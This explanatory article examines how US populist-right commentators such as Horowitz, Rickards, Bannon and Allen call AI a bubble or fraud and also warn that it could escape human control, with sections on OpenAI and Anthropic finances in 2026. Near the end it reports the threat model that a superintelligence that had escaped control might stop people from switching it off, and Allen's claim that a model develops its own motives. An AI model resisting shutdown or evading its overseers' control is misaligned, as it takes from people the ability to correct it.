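# Populist-right commentators on AI as a bubble and as a threat to humanity

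## The commentators and the five claims they make about AI

Populist-right commentators in the United States are among the most persistent critics of artificial intelligence (AI). They argue both that AI is an overpriced bubble or a fraud and that it could produce machines that dominate people. Blaze Media, a conservative company with a news site, podcasts and a quarterly magazine, has published both arguments. In November 2025 the columnist Daniel Horowitz argued in Blaze Media's *When the AI bubble bursts, guess who pays* that AI was a "speculative bubble" built on debt and was not transforming productivity. Some weeks later Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, told Jon Stokes that AI was "the most important thing that's happening in the history of the homo sapiens". Stokes's article, *Silicon Rebellion*, ran in Blaze Media's magazine.

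The two statements seem to conflict, but whether they do depends on what each man was claiming. Populist commentators make at least five different claims about AI, several of which share the label "hype".

### Seven outlets

The populist right is the part of the political right that sets the nation's ordinary citizens against elites in business, the media and government. Seven outlets give a fair picture of how it talks about AI. Three of them each present essentially one person's views.

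Bannon's *War Room*, which began in October 2019, is the most prolific. Bannon records it in a basement studio near the US Capitol for four hours every weekday and two on Saturdays, and the channel Real America's Voice carries the video. Correspondents and guests fill much of the airtime, but Bannon decides what positions the show takes. Joe Allen, its transhumanism editor, is the show's AI specialist, according to Lit Hub's *Joe Allen on Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. Allen studied cognitive science and human evolution as they bear on religion, worked as a rigger on arena tours, and wrote *Dark Aeon*, a book on transhumanism and AI. On a Blaze Media show, he defined transhumanism as the quest to use science and technology "to go beyond the human". Allen and Bannon do not agree on everything. Allen told Salon that when Bannon called transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy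 Spirit, Bannon probably meant it more literally than Allen would.

*The Tucker Carlson Show* is a weekly podcast of long interviews that Carlson launched in May 2024, a year after Fox News fired him. Much of what its audience hears about AI therefore comes from guests, whose views differ widely. Carlson has interviewed Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. RT's *Cómo la superinteligencia podría destruir el planeta* (2026) reported that he also interviewed Nate Soares about superintelligence. Soares co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence would kill everyone. The other outlet with one main voice is The Conservative Treehouse, a blog whose main writer signs as "Sundance".

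Blaze Media, Breitbart, WorldNetDaily and The American Conservative each publish many authors. Blaze Media was formed in 2018, when the broadcaster Glenn Beck's TheBlaze merged with CRTV, another conservative company, and it belongs to Beck's production company. Breitbart is a news site founded by Andrew Breitbart and run by Bannon before he joined Trump's 2016 campaign. WorldNetDaily is an older site with a strongly Christian outlook. The American Conservative, a magazine that Pat Buchanan helped found in 2002, is closer to the middle of the AI debate than the others. Its 2026 essay *The Right Needs AI Realism* urged the right to reject "both uncritical acceleration and reactionary panic" and argued that America should build AI while keeping it answerable to citizens.

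If Bannon contradicts himself on *War Room*, he has to explain it, but an apparent contradiction at Blaze Media may only be a disagreement between contributors. The opening pair is an example. Horowitz spoke for himself, Bannon was an interviewee, and Stokes, who runs the technology at an AI start-up and does not believe in superintelligence, disagreed with much of what Bannon had told him.

Guests such as Soares and Altman are not populist commentators, nor are the politicians who share the populists' worries. Nicastro (2026), in *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, counted several of those politicians among the right's "Skeptics", including Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. Nicastro found that the Skeptics were mostly in the more religious and populist parts of the right. Their worries include lost jobs, the power of a small elite, and the effects of chatbots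 on children.

### Populists against accelerationists

The populists' main opponents on AI are right-wing accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible with little regulation. They are mainly technology investors and their allies in the White House. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is mentioned most often. UnHerd reported that accelerationists cite competition with China as a reason not to regulate, while populists distrust coastal elites who build "machine gods" that could take workers' jobs.

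Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, White House correspondent of the conservative Daily Signal, described the White House's divide over AI in more detail on *War Room* in January 2026. *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026) summarises the interview. Mitchell counted four coalitions competing for Trump's attention. Andreessen's accelerationists want faster development. The other three oppose them: a populist coalition concerned with jobs and manufacturing, a national-security one concerned with Chinese influence, and a pro-family one concerned with suicides, deepfake pornography and chatbots' manipulation of children.

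This account of the coalitions comes from one faction's own show, and its count of three against one favors the host. The coalitions also overlap. In September 2026 Bannon spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington event where the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders also appeared. Bannon attacked the "oligarchs" of the technology industry, which is the populist case, and demanded that the United States cut China off from its chips and AI technology, which is the national-security case. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, noted that Sanders instead wanted a treaty with Beijing to pause advanced AI.

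The basic division also appears outside *War Room*. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide updated after the November 2026 midterm elections, listed the "Tech Right" and the "MAGA Populists" as separate factions. On the Tech Right, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz (not the Blaze columnist) each gave $25 million to a network of political committees that favours light regulation and preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides the states' own AI laws. The MAGA Populists had no such committees. Gage found them among the voters who turned against data centers, and among Republican candidates whom both the industry and its safety-minded critics courted.

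Preemption had already split Republicans in 2025, when the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Hawley opposed the moratorium in the Senate. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill but later told Salon that the moratorium was a "poison pill". According to The American Conservative's essay, more than 60 Trump allies urged the president in 2026 to require testing and approval of powerful AI models before their release. On May 21, Trump called off an order that would have set up only a voluntary scheme.

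Observers on the right have described the balance between the factions similarly. John Ehrett argued in The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* that the partnership of technologists and traditional conservatives had collapsed within a year, and that the technologists' priorities had taken precedence. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* approvingly quoted Greg Conti, who called the split over AI "the most momentous determinant of the future of the American right wing". Rachel Bovard, a populist and conservative policy strategist, told Stokes that she did not want the investor Peter Thiel to lead her coalition, because he did not share her values.

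### Five claims

The argument uses three terms throughout. *Superintelligence* is AI that exceeds the best humans at practically every mental task. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI roughly as capable as a human. (The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" differently, as a name for all AI.) A *bubble* is a rise in asset prices far beyond what the assets' future earnings can justify. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control.

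The price claim is that AI companies are worth much less than investors pay for them. Horowitz made it in his November 2025 column, comparing the dealings among Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle and Meta to those of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

Horowitz also makes the demand claim in his column, arguing that few people or firms would want AI without subsidy or pressure. He wrote that the build-out of data centers "has never been viable in a free market". Unlike the price claim, which is about shareholders, this claim is about customers. Horowitz does see value in some AI. In *The Great AI Lie*, a podcast episode from March 2026, he called the AI boom a scam but praised "edge computing", in which programs run on or near the machines that use them instead of in a distant data center. He thought this kind of AI could rebuild American manufacturing.

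The capability claim is that AI cannot do what its makers say. Its weak form is that AI cannot do so yet, and its strong form is that superintelligence will never exist. The weak form appears in Horowitz's January 2026 episode *AI Hype vs. Reality*, in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, "autocomplete on steroids". His criticism applies to one kind of AI and leaves room for a better kind later. *Superintelligence Will Never Arrive*, by the financial writer James Rickards, states the strong form in its headline.

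The strong form does not imply the weak one, despite the names. Rickards and Stokes both doubt superintelligence, but neither thinks present AI is useless. Rickards accepted that AI is a revolutionary technology that could eliminate many jobs, and Stokes reported that AI tools already did the work of entire teams of junior programmers at his company. The blunter idea that AI only mimics reasoning has become less common on the right. Nicastro wrote in August 2026 that few people still doubted how sophisticated AI was.

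The scare claim is that warnings about AI are marketing, a hoax or a pretext for regulation. The clearest examples come from conservative outlets beyond the seven. A Daily Wire piece on "AI hysteria" dwelt on how odd it was for Anthropic, a leading AI company about to sell shares to the public, to announce that its product might eliminate humanity. The Dossier made the pretext version of the claim in the title *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence*. People outside the right make the claim too. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Salon that many of the industry's warnings were in effect marketing, since talk of superintelligence helps the companies raise money.

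The danger claim is that people could build AI that is more capable than they are and that could escape their control. Bannon made this claim when he warned Stokes that the path to such machines "can't be reversed".

Populists have many other complaints about AI that are easy to confuse with the danger claim. Stokes listed water use, electricity bills, lost jobs and the political slant of chatbots, none of which requires a machine that outwits people. Bovard's religious worry does not require one either. She fears that ordinary chatbots could corrupt their users or open a door to evil, whereas Bannon means a superintelligence when he speaks of "summoning the demon". Bovard told Stokes that she was not "a complete doomer on AI". Catastrophic risk is also broader than the danger claim, because it includes disasters in which the machine does exactly what its user asks. For example, Nicastro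 mentioned the possibility that AI could help a psychopath build a weapon of mass destruction in a garage.

### What "AI is hype" can mean

"AI is hype" can express the price, demand, capability or scare claim, and speakers seldom say which. Horowitz's episode with Marcus, for example, has "AI Hype" in its title. One sentence of its publicity text describes language models as "failing to deliver real productivity", which is a capability claim, and as consuming huge amounts of capital "with little return", which is close to the price claim.

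The readings differ in what they are about, and so in the evidence that would tell against them.

| Claim | What "AI is hype" then means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Shares in AI companies cost too much | Profits large enough to repay the investment |
| Demand | Customers would leave without subsidy or pressure | People and firms choosing to pay the full cost |
| Capability, weak form | AI cannot yet do what its makers advertise | AI doing those things in tests and at work |
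| Capability, strong form | Superintelligence is a fantasy | Strictly, only a superintelligence |
| Scare | The warnings serve the people who give them | Warnings from people who gain nothing by them, or lose |

The strong capability claim is the hardest to test, because progress short of superintelligence can make it less plausible but cannot refute it. Such progress still changes minds, including that of Acemoglu, who is suspicious of the industry's warnings. He told Salon that he had once expected artificial general intelligence to be attainable within 60 years, but that recent improvements meant it might come sooner.

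## The case that AI is a bubble or a fraud

In his November 2025 column for Blaze Media, Daniel Horowitz combined the claims about price and demand. He argued that a technology people want can grow without taxpayers' help, so AI companies' requests for help from Washington meant that the boom depended on debt and political favors instead of paying customers. He predicted a crash followed by a public rescue, like those of the banks in 2008 and the car makers in 2009. His main evidence was a remark that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, had made the week before.

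### The backstop affair

Friar made the remark on November 5 at a Wall Street Journal conference in California, although Horowitz placed the interview on CNBC. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Says Bubble-Wary Market Needs More AI ‘Exuberance’* (2025) reported that investors were nervous about a bubble and that Friar thought they should show more "exuberance". She also spoke in favor of a government guarantee to help finance chips and data centers. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reported that she answered "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop, a government promise to cover a private company's debts if it cannot pay them.

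Friar explained that a guarantee makes loans cheaper and raises the share of the cost that lenders will finance. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion. Without a guarantee, lenders might advance $6 billion at 9 percent interest, and the company would have to find the other $4 billion. With a federal guarantee, they might advance $8 billion at 5 percent. The company would need to find only $2 billion, and its yearly interest would fall from $540 million to $400 million even though it borrowed more. If the company failed and the data center sold for $5 billion, taxpayers would cover the lenders' $3 billion loss.

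Late that night Friar wrote that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments". In a post the next day, Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had talked with the government about loan guarantees for American chip factories, but not for data centers, and said it had not formally applied for anything, according to Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout the same day. Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that other officials also said a backstop was not on the table.

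Horowitz believed none of these denials. He pointed to a podcast in which Altman had called the federal government "the insurer of last resort" when something becomes big enough, and he took this to mean financial insurance. According to CIOL's *Let the market decide* (2025), Altman's post accepted such a role for the state in catastrophes, such as an AI-driven cyberattack on a whole country, but rejected it for financing private data centers. Altman gave this explanation after the fact and had good reason to offer one, so it does not settle what he meant on the podcast.

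Horowitz's "smoking gun" was an October 27 letter from OpenAI to the White House science office. He called it leaked, but its first page is marked as approved for public release. In the letter, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, requested grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of materials and equipment that the AI industry needs, such as copper and electrical transformers. Horowitz quoted that request but overlooked one in the preceding paragraph that better supported his case, where Lehane asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. Senator Warren's office (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had also asked in March 2025 for tax credits and loans for companies building AI infrastructure.

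Altman's denial covered only guarantees for data centers, while OpenAI sought tax relief for them. Horowitz was right that the company wanted public money to make its expansion cheaper.

He had less support for his conclusion that the expansion could not happen without it. Any company would rather borrow at 5 percent than at 9, even if its project would be profitable at 9. A request for help shows that the company would benefit from it, but is weak evidence of how many customers the company has.

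The bailout Horowitz predicted has not come, but there has been no crash to test the prediction. The fear of a bailout extends beyond the right. Within two weeks of Friar's remark, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the White House that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the economy so that the government would have to step in. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025) summarizes her letter. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, seeing no parallel between technology companies and banks because failure is normal in Silicon Valley. Whether the government would step in depends largely on how many other firms would lose money if OpenAI failed, and therefore on the deals that connect them.

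### Commitments and circular deals

Horowitz also cited another interview, in which the investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman how a company with $13 billion in revenue could afford $1.4 trillion in spending commitments. Altman replied that he would be happy to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares. Horowitz thought Altman could be so dismissive because he knew the federal government would be the buyer of last resort.

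Spread over the eight years Altman mentioned, the commitments came to about $175 billion a year, more than 13 times the revenue Gerstner cited. Altman responded that OpenAI would end 2025 with annualized revenue of more than $20 billion and hoped to reach hundreds of billions by 2030, Reuters reported. Until then OpenAI needed outside money, which private investors have so far been willing to provide. They valued the company at $500 billion at the time of the exchange. By November 2026 it was completing a funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

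But some of the money comes from companies that sell to OpenAI. Horowitz called this an "accounting loop" among Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle and Meta.

In a simplified example of such a loop, a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends all of it on the chip maker's chips. The chips cost $4 billion to make, so the chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and $6 billion in profit. It also owns $10 billion worth of shares in the AI company. Yet no outside customer has paid for anything. In effect, the chip maker has exchanged chips that cost it $4 billion for shares whose value depends on what the AI company can earn with those chips.

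The stock market can magnify the result. If investors value the chip maker at 25 times its yearly profit, the extra $6 billion in profit adds $150 billion to its market value. If new investors then pay twice as much for shares in the AI company, the chip maker's stake rises to $20 billion, and it can report a gain of $10 billion without selling any shares. Both effects work in reverse. If the AI company's value fell, the chip maker would have to report a loss on its stake at the same time as the AI company, its best customer, was running out of money to buy chips.

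Whether the original deal was sound depends on how much people outside the loop pay to use the AI company's models. If they pay $5 billion a year, the chip maker's deal was as ordinary as a car maker lending its customers the price of a car. If they pay $1 billion, the chip maker's sales were never going to last. Circular deals make a supplier's sales poor evidence of demand and spread the damage if demand disappoints, but they do not show that demand is missing.

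Reuters put OpenAI's infrastructure agreements, including those with the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, at an estimated $1 trillion in total. Horowitz's inclusion of Meta is less convincing because Meta, unlike OpenAI, has a very profitable advertising business that can help pay for its data centers.

### Overpricing and fraud

Horowitz called the arrangement a "scam" and compared OpenAI's debts to a Ponzi scheme. Both terms imply that someone is deceiving buyers, which goes further than saying that prices are too high. Buyers can overpay for an asset without being deceived if they expect too much of it.

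In Pomona College's *Economics Professor Gary Smith Warns About AI Bubble*, Smith tells two stories about the South Sea Bubble of 1720 that illustrate the difference between fraud and a bubble. In the first, a promoter commits fraud by selling shares in "an undertaking of great advantage" that nobody may know anything about, then leaving England with the money. In the second, Isaac Newton recognizes the madness of the market and sells his South Sea shares at a profit, but buys again later that year, just before prices collapse, and loses £20,000.

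Horowitz's evidence supports the claim that AI is overpriced much better than the claim that it is a fraud. A Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with later investors' money and presents the payments as profits. OpenAI also relies partly on new investors' money, but it tells them that it is losing money. Enron, his other comparison, hid its debts, whereas Horowitz assembled his case from interviews, a letter marked for publication and spending commitments that Altman had announced himself.

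A more plausible example of deception emerged in October 2026. News outlets had reported in September that OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was $70 billion, but the company's own figure turned out to be about $50 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* described this as $20 billion less than investors "had been led to believe". The news unsettled AI shares, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026).

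*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) showed that the difference came from an accounting choice. When a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. Mills's sources said the $70 billion figure restated OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

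If that is right, the investors who wanted the comparison knew what they were getting, and the people misled were newspaper readers. It is still uncomfortable that a different convention could make one business look 40 percent larger when people were using such figures to value it. Mills also advised readers to be wary of claims about profit until the companies published full accounts.

### Revenue, losses and share prices in late 2026

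Anthropic published such accounts that autumn, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) covers the results. Less is public about OpenAI. An anonymous source gave its quarterly revenue to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in The Straits Times. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports the operating loss that OpenAI disclosed to investors. The two companies' revenue figures are not strictly comparable, for the reason Mills gave.

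| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | About 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Valuation in November | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

The claim about demand has held up poorly. Anthropic's revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier, and OpenAI's had almost tripled. The Straits Times attributed OpenAI's recovery partly to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for customers instead of only answering questions. OpenAI's president said in November that most of the company's revenue now came from businesses, according to Landymore.

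The claim may still be partly right, because customers may be paying less than it costs to serve them. OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in, so investors were paying for much of what its users received. By Lehane's account, most of the 800 million people who used its products each week in October 2025 paid nothing. Anthropic fits Horowitz's argument less well. Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion against $17 billion in revenue, so its customers nearly covered its costs. It had made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company blamed the return to a loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, and also on a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity.

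Critics of the industry can also cite much larger losses, but these mostly reflect Anthropic's rising valuation rather than money it spent. Anthropic's net loss was $23.3 billion for the quarter and $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The quarterly loss likewise came mostly from the company's convertible notes, a form of debt that lenders can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and the company must record the increase as a loss.

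The spending commitments are a more serious matter. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. When Horowitz wrote, OpenAI's commitments equaled more than 100 years of its revenue at the time. Anthropic can pay the $70 billion due within 12 months, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Paying the rest requires years of further growth, and growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

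Investors were not deterred. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from its share sale in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion. The shares opened 34 percent above the offer price, briefly taking that value past $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

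The claim that AI shares are overpriced should be tested against profits, because a high share price cannot refute it. Excluding stock-based pay and the charitable charge, Anthropic's operating margin was 15 percent in the third quarter, equivalent to about $10 billion a year in operating profit. Yearly profits of 10 percent on $1.5 trillion would be $150 billion, or 15 times as much. That increase would be absurd to expect of an ordinary company, but it is conceivable for one whose revenue has just grown twelvefold in a year, provided that competition does not force its prices down too far.

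Competition is already pushing some prices down. Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. OpenAI has also cut its prices aggressively. Horowitz's claim about prices is therefore still unresolved, and it is the most defensible part of his case. The crash he forecast a year ago has not happened, although he gave no date for it.

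### Rickards's case against superintelligence

Horowitz's argument is about money. James Rickards, who also advertises on *War Room*, added an argument about the technology itself in *Superintelligence Will Never Arrive*, which the financial newsletter The Daily Reckoning published in the summer of 2025. He first warned investors that the market looked like a "super-bubble" and could fall by half or more. He then explained why he expected AI to stop improving well short of superintelligence.

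Some of Rickards's reasons concern limits on energy and training data. He considered energy the tightest limit because each small improvement in AI requires a far larger increase in electricity. AI systems learn from text on the internet, and as earlier systems produce more of that text, later ones learn from the errors in it. He concluded that the machines were "getting dumber not smarter". Experts could select better data by hand, but he thought this would use up much of the value that AI was supposed to add.

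Such limits can make progress slow or expensive, but they don't prove that it will never reach a given point, because engineers may learn to do more with less. In a follow-up that September, *Superintelligence is Beyond Reach*, Rickards (2025) praised small language models that use much less energy and learn from data chosen by specialists. He presented them as bad news for investors in giant data centers, which they may be, but they are also a way around the shortages on which he had based his forecast. In the same piece he softened "never" to "perhaps ever", then returned to "never" some paragraphs later.

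Rickards's first argument for "never" was that computers cannot, in principle, have common sense, which he identified with abductive logic. Abduction is reasoning from incomplete evidence to the most likely explanation, as a doctor does with a patient's symptoms. Rickards described an experiment in which an AI system and some young children had to draw a circle using a ruler, a teapot or a third object such as a stove. The AI chose the ruler because it is a drawing instrument, like a compass, and failed. The children traced the round bottom of the teapot.

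He predicted that every future contest would end the same way, because nobody can program common sense. But one contest shows only what one system did. Language models also acquire their skills in training, rather than from developers programming them rule by rule. They learned to write grammatical English this way, though nobody had written down all the rules of English. So a machine might be able to learn common sense even if nobody can put it into rules.

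His other candidate was the "law of conservation of information", which he credited to his collaborator William Dembski, a mathematician known for advocating intelligent design. According to Rickards, the law means that a computer can find existing information faster than people can but cannot find anything new.

The mathematics behind such laws only compares a search with blind guessing. Suppose a blind guess finds a hidden object one time in a million and a cleverer method finds it one time in a thousand. This thousandfold advantage, about ten bits of information, must come from somewhere, such as a clue about where to look. An AI system can get its clues from training data, the structure of a problem or a program that checks its attempts. The laws do not rule out its finding something that no human has found.

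By late 2026 AI had done so in mathematics. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The same month Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about them on his blog. Both companies supplied versions that a proof-checking program can verify, so these proofs are not the confident fabrications Rickards warned about.

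A proof is implicit in the axioms of mathematics whether a human or an AI finds it. Rickards counts human work as new, so he can't consistently dismiss the AI's proof as merely uncovering what was already there. The results also support a prediction that he had dismissed. He quoted Altman's expectation that AI would produce "novel insights" by 2026 as part of what he called "all nonsense".

Rickards also cited an Apple paper, which found that reasoning models suffered a "complete accuracy collapse" once puzzles became complex enough. He treated this as a permanent limit that more computing power could not overcome, although the finding described the models of mid-2025.

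Rickards's strong claim about capability has not been disproved, because nobody has built a superintelligence and skill at computer-checkable proofs does not guarantee common sense. But his best reason for believing it no longer holds. His commercial argument has held up better. He observed that newcomers could train cheap systems on the output of expensive ones, and he expected this to end "sky-high profit projections" without ending AI. The price cuts of 2026 are consistent with that. Rickards still promotes the bubble thesis, and in June 2026 he advertised a presentation that named July 29 as a date for investors to watch, according to GlobeNewswire's *1999 Called. It Wants Its Bubble Back* (2026). Anthropic's record share sale came less than four months after that date.

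### Bannon on the people who build AI

Steve Bannon has also been dismissive, though more of the industry's leaders than of their technology. On *War Room* on November 6, 2025, the day after Friar's remark, he mocked "boy geniuses" who he said had never accomplished anything, and complained that the country had bet its economy on them. He called them "completely and totally incompetent" outside "a very narrow area of tech", according to Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as "boy geniuses"* (2025).

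Bannon's remark sounds like the capability claim, but he exempted building AI, the one area that matters to that claim. People can be very good at building AI and hopeless at finance or politics. The proofs of 2026 are good evidence of the skill, and Friar's two statements in one day were a fair example of the weakness. Bannon was judging whether the industry's leaders deserve public money or public trust, and what their models achieve cannot test that judgment.

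### Warnings as a sales pitch

The claim that warnings about AI are a scare tactic is the least developed part of the case that AI is a bubble or a fraud. Horowitz's column is about loans and subsidies and does not discuss whether the warnings are sincere. Rickards came closer to making the claim. He ridiculed the idea that people would be to computers as apes are to people, and he ended by calling Altman "just another Silicon Valley salesman". In his account, talk of "machine masters" helps sell a product that does not exist. The bluntest versions have come from others on the right, including President Trump, who has called AI risk a hoax.

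People who claim that AI companies' warnings are self-serving often conflate two motives that call for different evidence. If the warnings are marketing, they should attract investors, and if they are a pretext for regulation, companies should be using them to obtain rules that hurt their competitors.

The claim that warnings about AI are marketing has some support. Anthropic warned that its product might eliminate humanity and then completed the largest share sale in history, so the warning evidently did not frighten buyers away. This does not prove that the warning attracted them, because they may have been drawn by the company's twelvefold increase in revenue.

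In OpenAI's letter to the White House, Lehane based the case for grants, loans and tax credits on competition with China, new jobs and the shortage of electricity. He appealed to the fear of losing to China rather than the fear of losing control of machines. The letter therefore fits poorly with the idea that the industry gets public money chiefly by talking about AI doom. Lehane also asked for less regulation, in the form of faster permits and environmental reviews for power lines and building sites, but that request does not show what rules OpenAI wants for AI models.

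Even if AI companies exaggerate the danger of AI for profit, the danger could still be real. The claim that they stoke fear to sell their products also cannot explain warnings from people who have no AI to sell. Nate Soares earns some money from his book on superintelligence, but he argues that no company should build it.

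## The warning that machines could come to rule people

Steve Bannon agrees with Soares that someone has to stop the AI companies. In mid-2025, according to Salon, he told *War Room* listeners that AI would bring "the most fundamental radical transformation in all human history" and that "it must be stopped". His reasons, which are scattered across interviews and broadcasts and which Joe Allen largely shares, are these: AI companies intend to build machines more capable than people, nobody knows how to control such machines, nobody could undo the step once the companies had taken it, and the public never agreed to any of this.

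The first three premises make up the claim that the machines are dangerous. The fourth would be a fair complaint even if the machines were perfectly safe.

### Where the premises come from

Bannon bases the first premise on what the industry's own leaders say. In his interview for Blaze Media, he recalled one of them predicting that in less than ten years AI was "gonna make all the decisions", then adding, "Let's just hope it's good AI." OpenAI's charter sets a milder goal, artificial general intelligence, defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems would replace workers, which is different from ruling them. But Bannon did not invent the ambition to go further. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in January 2025 that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond artificial general intelligence, at superintelligence.

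The argument that the companies might succeed comes from researchers. According to Salon's summary, the mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted in a 1993 paper that people would be able to build a machine more intelligent than themselves by 2030. That machine could then design a better one, and so on. Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky expect a similar loop. Stokes objects that AI specialists are unusually bad judges of how close superintelligence is, because they measure progress by competing on standard tests.

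The second premise also came from researchers, and company leaders have increasingly endorsed it. According to Common Dreams, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has warned that machines will become very hard to control as they grow more intelligent. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026) reported that leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI called in September 2026 for AI development to slow down so that people could keep control of it.

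The leaders themselves evidently think that a disaster is less likely than not. The claim that "nobody knows how to control it" is about the state of research today. StationLM's *The Last Invention*, a machine-made summary of a podcast on AI, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of AI going "really badly" at 25 percent, and that Elon Musk puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent.

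The third premise has the least support. Bannon told Stokes, "You can't unwind this," but didn't explain why. He could have meant that a superintelligence that had escaped control would prevent people from switching it off, which is why researchers fear that people might not get a chance to correct the first serious mistake. Or he could have meant that a country that depends on AI in its offices, schools and army will never give it up. That could happen with machines no more capable than today's, but the obstacle would be political, and countries do sometimes abandon technologies they depend on, as Germany did with nuclear power.

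Allen stated the fourth premise most plainly. At a Dallas debate in September 2026, he said that people like him were "subject to the decisions made by billionaires, and we were not consulted", according to *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026). Bannon likewise signed a Humans First letter objecting to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public, The Standard reported.

Allen's opponent in Dallas was Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the data company Palantir. Lonsdale placed AI in an American tradition of growth through new technology, along with the first airplane, the 747 and the railroads. This is a reasonable reply, because the public never voted on whether to build the airplane. The railroads fit Allen's argument better, since Congress voted land and loans for the first transcontinental line. But voters could demand safer airplanes after the early ones crashed.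 If Bannon is right that AI cannot be unwound, they would have to give or refuse their consent before anyone built it, so the complaint about consent is strongest if the third premise is true.

None of the four premises is religious, so a listener who rejects Bannon's religious beliefs can still accept the whole danger claim. Musk used the religious-sounding phrase "summoning the demon" about AI in a 2014 interview, long before Bannon did. Bannon's faith gives him a separate reason to oppose the project. He told Stokes that the Holy Spirit makes people the image of God, "and now this is man doing it".

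### Bannon and Allen on Mythos

On April 8, 2026, Bannon and Allen applied their argument to a real model, Mythos. Anthropic had announced the model but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. The company gave access to a few firms, including Microsoft and Nvidia, so they could repair their products. According to StationLM's automatic transcript of the broadcast, *Episode 5284* (2026), Allen told listeners that Mythos had found and exploited weaknesses in practically every operating system and web browser. Bannon considered it a far more imminent threat to Americans than Iran's nuclear program.

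Bannon stressed that Mythos "taught itself" to hack, and suggested that its creators "don't have control of it". He invited Allen to correct him, and Allen partly did. Allen said that Anthropic could turn the model on and off, limit its connections to the outside world, and "simply shut it down right now", but that it lacked complete control over what the model did while running. After a commercial break, Bannon nevertheless repeated that Anthropic was "telling you they can't control this".

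Allen had described a powerful system that could surprise its makers but that they could still switch off. Bannon took him to mean that they had already lost control of it. Everything Allen reported fits Allen's own account, and it counts against applying the third premise to Mythos, because Anthropic could still switch the system off.

Allen also explained how a model can acquire abilities that nobody planned. He said engineers now "grow" a digital brain by training it on nearly all digital information, instead of writing each skill by hand. Allen put Mythos at 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, against one trillion for OpenAI's older GPT-4, though he gave no source for either figure. He compared this increase to the larger brains of cleverer animals and said that the system "develops its own kind of motives".

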